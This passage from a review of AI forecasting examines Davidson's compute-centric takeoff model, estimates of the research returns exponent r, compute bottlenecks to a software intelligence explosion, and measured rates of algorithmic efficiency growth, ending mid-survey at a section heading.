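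Separating the explanations requires knowing each model's training compute. The exponent could then be estimated by comparing models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Comparing two recipes at the same compute would show the gain from better algorithms, and repeating that comparison at several budgets would show whether the new recipe had changed the exponent or only shifted the curve. Ho and colleagues could try to separate these effects for 231 earlier language models because they had both dates and compute estimates. OpenAI's graph gives only dates, and Raschka has asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. On 4 December Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve, which also falls over time and is also plotted against dates.

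## 2023 to 2026: takeoff models and the returns to research

The forecasts described so far treat the growth rate of effective compute as an input. If AI begins to do AI research, that growth rate will depend on how good the AI already is, and the returns exponent, r, describes the strength of this feedback. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) added this feedback to the biological anchors model. Its median date for AI that could do all cognitive work is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 Davidson attributes to biological anchors, although both use the same distribution of compute requirements.

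### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson mainly asks how long takeoff will last, which he defines as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. The full version of his study, *Takeoff speeds report*, weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable, and that organisations could rearrange their work for it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run all the copies of the AI that the work requires. The 20% starting point, which Davidson calls fairly arbitrary, corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

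The length of takeoff is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the effective compute gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI for all tasks and the amount needed for 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run:

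effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expects that, without any help from AI, this product would at first grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth would slow to about 0.4 once developers can no longer devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to one run. At these rates, crossing four orders of magnitude takes about eight years, and each further order of magnitude adds two and a half years.

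AI speeds up research by automating some of its tasks. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Developers can also run far more AI workers on the automated tasks than there were people doing them, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks limit it. In Davidson's formula, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)^3, so automating half of them multiplies it by between 2 and 8. The exponent of 3 follows from his guess about how far plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another.

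Davidson's detailed simulation with his best guesses gives a takeoff of about 12 years without AI's contribution and 5 years with it. When he drew the inputs from probability distributions, the median was about 3 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median was below 5 years partly because the draws had to be consistent with how little AI could automate in 2023. This constraint ruled out wide gaps combined with low compute requirements and reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

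### Estimating the effective compute gap

Nobody has measured how much more compute AI would need to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, so Davidson combined several rough arguments. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude. Language models also seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others.

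Evidence from biology suggests a smaller gap. According to data Davidson cites, a person with a 10% larger brain scores about 5 IQ points higher. He extrapolates "heroically" from this that a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. If a tenfold larger network also needs ten times the data, training it takes 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude.

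The gap also depends on the horizon length from Cotra's model, for which no fit supplied a value. If training with feedback every few seconds is enough for 20% of tasks, but the hardest tasks require feedback over months, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude. Practical obstacles narrow it, because where an organisation has to redesign a job before AI can do any of it, AI that can do part of the job may be almost good enough to do it all. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

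*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's comments on the study, disputes how Davidson combined this evidence. The gap is the difference between the easiest and hardest useful tasks for an AI, so the compute needed to progress from beginner to champion within one game is weak evidence of its size. The reviewer also regards the benchmark and brain-size figures as lower bounds. Davidson seemed to average them, but only the largest lower bound matters. The objection is sound and implies a gap of at least four orders of magnitude, or more than five if the argument about horizon length is right.

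### Fitted inputs and judgements

In the table, only the two returns to research come from a fit to historical data.

| Input | Davidson's best guess | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement for all tasks | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Judgement, from biological anchors |
| Effective compute gap | 4 orders of magnitude | Judgement |
| Returns to hardware research | 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending | Fit |
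| Returns to software research | 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending | Fit to an assumed rate of progress |
| Growth of hardware research spending | 17% a year | Judgement, from past growth of research spending in this and other fields |
| Growth of software research spending | 25% a year | Judgement |
| World spending on AI chips | Doubles every 3 years | Judgement |
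| Share of chips in the largest run | Triples every year up to a cap | Judgement |

The growth rates for spending apply after what Davidson calls "wake-up", when investors recognise AI's economic potential. He assumes this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks.

Even the fitted return to software research, the model's r, depends on a judgement. Most measurements in particular fields suggested that software efficiency doubled every one to two years, but Davidson assumed 2.5 years for training the most general AI. He compared that rate with a "shaky" estimate of how fast research spending had grown and got an r of 1.25. A doubling time of one year would have given about 3.1.

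The model also treats better software as a fixed multiplier at every scale. The reviewer points to measurements in which loss fell with compute to the power 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The advantage of transformers therefore grows about 150-fold between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP, which a fixed multiplier omits. This difference in exponents would shift the model by more than two orders of magnitude, over half the width of the gap.

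GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, also converts effective compute into a share of automated tasks and lets research improve hardware and software. But it calculates how much investors would choose to spend, given the returns they expect and the cost of expanding quickly, rather than assuming a wake-up followed by fixed growth rates. The modellers still have to make assumptions about how investors behave and how far ahead they look.

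### The assumed spread of task difficulty

Davidson's model uses a compute requirement for every level of automation, including the 6% that triggers wake-up. Its code derives all of them from two numbers, the requirement for 100% automation and the gap. The gap therefore sets the spacing between requirements below 20% as well as above it.

Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson assumed, but has learned nothing new about the easiest 20%. The forecaster would raise the requirement for 100% of tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and widen the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements from four orders of magnitude to seven, which keeps the 20% requirement at 10^32 FLOP.

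| Share of tasks automated | Requirement with a gap of 4 orders | Requirement with a gap of 7 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

The requirement for 5% falls about twelvefold. Wake-up arrives about 2.5 years sooner, so investment rises sooner and AI reaches 20% sooner. Making full automation harder therefore brings the early milestones forward. The assumption has some logic, since if the hard tasks are widely spread, the easy tasks may be too. But a forecaster who believes only that the last tasks are harder cannot express that view in the model. If the requirements below 20% are instead fixed fractions of the requirement for 20%, the early milestones do not change, and takeoff in this example lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

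Davidson's related finding is easier to defend. If the requirement for all tasks is held fixed, a wider gap brings full automation forward, because weaker AI is then easier to build and starts speeding up research earlier.

### The threshold at r = 1

Once AI can do all the research, the returns exponent determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this with a toy model. An AI running on a fixed stock of chips writes one research paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, longer than the two months the first doubling took. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling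 requires less than twice the research of the one before.

The usual equation, which comes from the economics of growth, expresses the same idea with two exponents:

S' = R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, S' is how fast it rises, and R is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. It is below 1 if they get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software:

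S'/S = R^λ / S^β

While people do the research and their effort grows at a steady rate, software settles into steady growth too. The top and bottom of the fraction must then grow equally fast, which means that S grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is the returns exponent:

r = λ/β

If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort R is proportional to software efficiency S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if r = λ/β is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

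If β = 1, r equals λ. Ten doublings multiply S by 1,024. The growth rate is then 1,024^0.2 = 4 times its starting value if r = 1.2, and a quarter of its starting value if r = 0.8. Two forecasters with these estimates of r would therefore differ by a factor of 16 in the growth rate they predict after ten doublings.

The size of this effect also depends on λ. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the growth rate after ten doublings is only 1.4 times higher. Progress can be fast even when it is slowing down. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold within a year.

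### Published estimates of r

Economists estimated r before AI forecasters needed it. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at about 0.32 for the whole US economy, in a study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27, close to their more careful estimate.

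Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) refitted these data in *Estimating Idea Production* and added five kinds of software. They estimated an r of about 0.25 for the US economy from 66 year-to-year changes. Research effort and productivity had risen almost in parallel, so the data contain only about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Their estimate of r assumes that measured research effort affected productivity, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

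The best software data concern Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how much each version improves and how many tests they run, which gave the team 255 data points. The team estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth of efficiency, 55% a year, by the growth of testing, 23%, would have given 2.4. The choice of method therefore determined whether r was well above the threshold or just below it. The simpler method works best when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a neural network.

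For the other four kinds of software, the team had one data point each, an average rate of improvement over a period of 4 to 21 years. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. Because one observation cannot determine several unknowns, they began with a deliberately vague prior distribution, whose 90% interval for r ran from 0.03 to 38, and updated it with the data point. Some of the observations are rough. For SAT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, the rate comes from a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and the rule that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

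The table shows 90% intervals. Those for chess and the US economy are approximate, calculated from the standard errors. The last row gives the bounds that Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, chose for AI research as a whole.

| Field | Data points | Central estimate of r | Range | Position relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 66 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 | Below |
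| Chess (Stockfish) | 255 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | Straddles |
| Linear programming | 1 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Straddles |
| Computer vision | 1 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Straddles |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Straddles |
| SAT solvers | 1 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Above |
| Davidson and Houlden | Adjusted from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Straddles |

Only SAT solvers have a range wholly above the threshold, and they have the weakest data. The ranges are also valid only if the team chose the right measure of effort and the right equation, and a single observation is not enough to test those choices. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that the threshold does not apply exactly to all these fields. The threshold concerns how much compute it takes to run an AI researcher, whereas the vision figure measures the compute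 needed to train a network and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience an AI needs.

The vision estimate also depends on a scaling exponent. The underlying rate, a doubling of efficiency every nine months, comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study, in which the doubling time is proportional to a fitted scaling exponent. If that exponent were 20% higher and nothing else changed, efficiency would double every 10.8 months. Dividing the growth rates would then give an r of about 1.2 instead of 1.45, which is about halfway to the threshold.

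### From computer vision to AI research

Davidson and Houlden start from the vision estimate of 1.4, which they consider to be based on the best-quality data. Erdil and his co-authors consider the chess data the best. The choice matters because the vision estimate is above 1 and the chess estimate is below 1. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments to their starting estimate.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
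|---|---|
| Starting point, computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with easy improvements still to find | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The fourth adjustment multiplies r by 9/16, based on measured doubling times for image recognition. OpenAI's method, which holds performance fixed, gave 16 months, compared with nine in the vision study. The other four adjustments depend mostly on judgement. Each of the five changes r by more than 0.2, the gap between the final figure and the threshold.

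The deduction for experimental compute is open to question. Davidson and Houlden define r as λα/β, where α is the share of research input that comes from labour rather than compute. They use α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so λ/β, the ratio Erdil's team estimated, is 2.4 in their model. If labour and compute each contribute half, and both grew equally fast in the past, removing the growth in compute should halve r. Davidson and Houlden reduce it by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. This is consistent with α = 0.5 only if useful experimental compute grew a third as fast as research labour.

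They do give a reason for a small deduction. The most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and developers cannot run more of these experiments than before, because the training runs have grown along with the supply of chips. But halving r at this step and keeping the later adjustments in proportion would give about 0.8. Their stated 60% chance that progress at first speeds up follows from where the bounds, 0.4 and 3.6, lie relative to the threshold. If the whole distribution moved down to a median of 0.8, the chance would be about 40%.

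The time needed for the first thousandfold improvement in software, about ten doublings, depends more on a judgement about the initial speed-up than on which side of the threshold r falls. The simulation begins when a developer can replace each researcher with 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. Its central assumption is that this immediately makes software progress eight times faster, so that a doubling takes 11 days instead of three months. With λα at its central value of 0.3 and r held constant, ten doublings then take 3.2 months at r = 1.2 and 4.8 months at r = 0.8. If the initial speed-up is 2, the bottom of the range, they take 13 months at r = 1.2.

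The value of r matters more as the takeoff continues. If r stayed at 1.2, doublings would shorten so quickly that software efficiency would become infinite after 11 months. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by assuming a limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. They lower r by the same amount at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. An r that starts at 1.2 falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. They estimate about a 60% chance that three years of AI progress at recent rates will happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years of progress will. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and consider the distance to the limit especially uncertain.

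### When compute limits research

The strength of the feedback depends on whether AI researchers can make progress without more chips. Machine learning research relies on experiments, which use compute, so a million AI researchers sharing enough compute for a thousand may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with a formula that economists use for labour and machinery:

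Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is human and AI research labour. All three equal 1 today. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and each input limits how much the other can raise the pace. If compute stays at 1, even unlimited labour can raise the pace only to 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level.

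| ρ | Elasticity σ | Maximum pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

With any σ below 1, progress eventually slows even if r would otherwise be well above 1, because extra labour stops helping while improvements keep getting harder to find. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1, so their model avoids this slowdown.

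Economic estimates of ρ mostly lie between −1.2 and −0.15. One study of US manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. Epoch AI has used that figure to argue that a feedback loop in software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold, while noting that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. As in the Direct Approach, the formula uses the reciprocal of a small number, so slight revisions matter a great deal, and raising ρ from −0.15 to −0.1 raises the maximum pace tenfold.

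The ceiling also depends on the assumption that compute and labour limit progress equally today. Suppose instead that they limited it equally at some earlier date, and that compute per researcher has since grown 10,000-fold. Labour would now be the scarce input, and with ρ at −0.4, unlimited labour could raise the pace of progress more than 10,000-fold instead of sixfold. A forecaster therefore cannot calculate the ceiling from an estimate of ρ alone.

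Forethought's note offers several replies to the objection. The economic estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods give values of ρ nearer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, and AI researchers could reorganise much faster. Studies of manufacturing also measure the effect of adding more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

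Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Algorithmic progress has continued over the past decade even though the world can now run fewer experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. This is good evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size are informative. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with no new compute, because researchers' total compute grew enormously over the same decade. Epoch AI observes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, which could mean that new hardware makes new algorithms possible.

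The note also argues that the economic estimates imply implausibly low ceilings, because its author thinks unlimited superhuman researchers would surely speed up progress more than tenfold. This is a judgement about the disputed quantity itself, so it should persuade only readers who already share it. The note concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would limit progress only after several orders of magnitude of improvement. It gives a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

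Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula. In the basic version, compute and labour were good substitutes, with σ above 1. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter at the frontier, σ was below 1. Four companies over eleven years provide too little data to settle which version is right, and the answer depends on the same question about large experiments on which the two sides disagree.

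Compute can weaken the feedback even if σ is exactly 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates from AI laboratories of about 1.1 for software, 1.3 for research compute and 0.85 for labour. Dividing software growth by labour growth alone gives an r of 1.3, just above the threshold. If compute accounts for two thirds of the research input, dividing by the weighted growth of both inputs gives about 0.95. AI can supply only the labour, which is the remaining third, so the r that governs the feedback is about 0.3. The article proposes testing such assumptions directly, for example by giving researchers randomly sized compute budgets and measuring their progress.

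## 2020 to 2025: growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute, the first part of effective compute, is fairly easy to track. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure. Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, because researchers have to infer it from models that differ in many other ways. In 2020 Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Most later estimates are between two and three times a year, and a few are far higher.

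### Six image classifiers

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. For that study, two OpenAI researchers measured how much computation it took to train later networks to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. They trained each network only until it reached AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Six networks, starting with AlexNet, each needed the least computation of any network up to that time. The last, EfficientNet-b0 of 2019, needed 44 times less than AlexNet. On that trend, the computation required halves every 16 months, so algorithms become 1.7 times as efficient each year.

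Cotra also considered a halving time of 13 months for commercial optimisation software, and a range of 13 to 36 months that a colleague drew from a 2013 survey of six fields. She then used her judgement to choose a slower rate of one halving every two to three years. She argued that ImageNet is a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers were trying to improve directly, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and see how much compute it took. A transformative model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to change this number, and she had spent less time on it than on any other main input.

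The OpenAI researchers, by contrast, thought the figure of 44 probably underestimated progress in image recognition, because it counts only reductions in the computation needed to reach a score that AlexNet had already reached. It leaves out the progress that first made that score possible. They also found faster progress in other areas, such as machine translation, where the computation needed for a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years, or almost fourfold a year. A forecaster who relied on translation instead of ImageNet would have assumed faster progress than most later studies found.

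The measured gains also depended on small choices in the experiment. Switching the later networks to a smoothly falling learning rate often raised the gains two- to fourfold. If AlexNet's creators had stopped training the network once it was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

### Rates from fitted scaling laws

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu used published results for more than a hundred image classifiers, without retraining any, to fit an equation in which accuracy depends on compute, data and the year of publication. Their compute exponent of 0.154 and yearly improvement of 0.159 imply that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a mean doubling time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, equivalent to yearly gains of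 about tenfold to 1.4-fold. The compute exponent could plausibly lie between 0.075 and 0.229. If the yearly improvement stayed fixed, the doubling time would be 4 months at the lower value and 12 months at the higher.

They also objected that the earlier method's result depends on the target accuracy. By their estimates, the computation needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, and the computation needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. (These percentages count only the network's first guess, on which AlexNet scores about 63%.) *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's report, attributes her error to this tenfold range. Algorithms for frontier AI improved faster because frontier AI is a harder target than AlexNet's score.

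That explanation is only partly convincing. Between 60% and 84% accuracy, the halving time falls only from 7.7 to 5.4 months. Nearly all of the variation in halving time comes from the last step, up to a score that older networks might not have reached with any amount of compute. The OpenAI researchers also tried a harder target, an accuracy of 92.9% on their own measure, and found a halving time of 17 months instead of 16. Near AlexNet's level, the two studies differ by a factor of two on the same task, so the method mattered at least as much as the target over most of the range of targets.

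For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a similar equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or grew 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). When they pooled the ten best of about 90 versions of the equation, they got a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI uses in its growth figures is based largely on this study.

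Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain. Ho's team warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and that some inventions might help only large models or only small ones. Their method also cannot separate better algorithms from better training text.

Companies also choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias estimates of progress. If companies with better algorithms use less data, models trained on a lot of data will tend to have worse algorithms. Data will then seem to help less than it does, and the fitted data exponent will be too low. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by that exponent, so it will be too high. If companies with better algorithms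 use more data, the estimate will be too low. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

The premise is reasonable, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. To estimate the direction and size of the error, Whitfill compares Ho's data exponent of about 0.04 with the value of about 0.37 from controlled experiments. As a first approximation, this suggests that the published rate of progress is about nine times too high. If that applied to the whole rate, it would fall from 2.7-fold a year to 1.12-fold, slower than even Cotra assumed.

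The two exponents are not directly comparable, because the 0.37 applies to reducible loss (the loss above an irreducible floor), whereas Ho and colleagues generally fitted equations with no floor, which gives lower exponents. The 2020 scaling-law study also had no floor, and its data exponent was about 0.10. Ho's value is lower than that by a factor of about two and a half, compared with nine for the 0.37. Leaving out the floor also shrinks the estimated yearly improvement, so much of the effect cancels when that improvement is divided by the exponent, and Ho's team found that adding a floor hardly changed the doubling time. Some bias is likely, but the comparison does not support a ninefold correction.

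### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to account for the 22,000-fold gain one invention at a time. At small scale, the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain, although their separate gains multiply to 21.7. The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that most of the missing gain could come from a difference in scaling exponents.

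Reducible loss fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and as C^−0.089 for transformers built in the style of 2017. To match such a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to

C^(0.089/0.067) = C^1.33

The transformer's efficiency advantage is the ratio of the two budgets, so it grows as C^0.33. Ten times the compute roughly doubles it.

The transformer's advantage over LSTMs therefore keeps growing even if researchers invent nothing new. If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as the team assumes, the advantage grows by about 60% a year. The team's own figure, for a more modern transformer, is 63%. Without any new inventions, each year's models would still show rapid algorithmic progress when compared with LSTMs, but none when compared with earlier transformers.

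Algorithmic gains since 2012 total 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352-fold, the Chinchilla recipe 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. At 10^16 FLOP the total would be only about 20-fold. The 3,360-fold gain is 2.1-fold a year, which the paper contrasts with 2.83-fold for Ho's estimate. But Ho's 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years is 2.5-fold a year, so the two estimates are closer than the paper's comparison suggests.

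LSTMs are the wrong baseline for a forecast like Cotra's, though, because she stated her compute requirement in FLOP using 2020 algorithms, and transformers were already standard by then. Dividing 3,360 by 352 leaves a gain of less than tenfold by 2023, not counting any gain from better training text.

If algorithmic gains depend on scale, no single yearly multiplier can describe them, and algorithmic progress slows when spending growth slows. If compute grew twofold a year instead of 4.1-fold, for example, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 26% a year instead of 60%. Cotra and Davidson both expect spending growth to slow eventually, so a forecast that holds the rate of algorithmic progress constant after that point would give dates that are too early.

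Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how compute growth affects algorithmic progress, using an earlier version of the same experiments. With budgets growing as they did from 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer. The slowdown from holding compute fixed could be larger. In the experiments, mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token, counted as a constant twofold gain, but other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept growing with compute.

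The same reasoning applies to takeoff models that hold the stock of chips fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case where better algorithms help only a developer with enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated research would bring no large advance until more chips arrived. Forethought notes that scale dependence could also raise estimates of future progress. If each new scale makes different inventions possible, the rate of progress at old scales is weak evidence of what researchers would find at 10^32 FLOP.

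### The range of estimates by 2026

Benchmarks can measure progress without using loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability and estimates how much less compute later models needed to reach the same point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports the result as about sixfold a year. The uncertainty is large. In a direct check on individual models, the yearly gain in capability at a fixed budget ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units. *The Closing Window* (2026) surveys published figures and gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

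*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes only a 7.5-fold gain to algorithms that all developers share, over a period in which frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, those shared algorithms account for about a fifth of the combined growth, whereas algorithms account for nearly half in Epoch AI's figures.

Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates of efficiency growth in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate is for the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. Judging by the prices of models with downloadable weights, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year.

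The table shows how each rate would affect a forecast whose threshold is twelve orders of magnitude away if physical compute grew at a steady 3.6-fold a year, the observed rate in Alexander's retrospective. Brackets give the published ranges.

| Source of the rate | Gain from algorithms per year | Years to cover twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 17.9 |
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 1.7 | 15.3 |
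| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 | 13.7 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 12.6 (8.4 to 16.2) |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | 2.5 (1.4 to 10.4) | 12.5 (7.6 to 17.2) |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 12.2 (8.8 to 14.8) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 9.0 |
| Highest figure in *The Closing Window* | 60 | 5.1 |

The central estimates between 2.1 and 2.7 produce timelines that differ by only a year and a half, because physical compute supplies a large part of the growth in every row. The published ranges are much wider than the spread of these central estimates.

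Small differences between these rates matter in takeoff models. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a returns exponent, r, of 1.07. With the same staff growth, r would be about 1.3 if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year and about 0.86 if it grew 2.1-fold, which is below the threshold for accelerating progress. Software progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

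### Davidson's model with the observed rates

In 2025 a forecaster, identified in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* as John Crox, reran Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's measurements. In the model's original settings, effective compute at first grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's measurements implied growth of about 12-fold a year, combining a four- to fivefold increase in physical compute with a threefold gain from algorithms.

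The update also assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the work in AI research. Because the model uses a fixed spacing between levels of automation, this assumption lowered the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute | Late 2034 |
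| New estimate of present automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The new growth rate moved the date by five or six years, less than the eight years from the estimate of present automation. That estimate is a judgement, and the update states that anything from 1% to 10% is reasonable and that the number is hard to ground in evidence. The two effects also overlap, because each order of magnitude takes less time when growth is faster, so removing nearly four of them saves six years instead of eight.

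Faster growth has a smaller effect in Davidson's model than the date formula alone would predict, because the model's 2.5-fold rate applies only to the early years. Growth speeds up later anyway, as investors commit more money and AI takes over research tasks, so a faster start saves less time. Under the formula, the 18 years from 2022 to 2040 would shrink to less than seven, since 12-fold growth is 2.7 times as fast as 2.5-fold growth on a logarithmic scale.

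The update reproduced the threefold gain from algorithms by leaving r at 1.25 and raising the growth of research inputs from 18% to 140% a year (2.4^1.25 is about 3). Slower growth in inputs with a higher r would give the same gain but make the later takeoff more abrupt. The observed rate of progress fits both combinations, so choosing between them requires a separate measurement of research effort. Tadepalli's figure for staff growth happens to agree with the update's choice.

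### Growth of 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold

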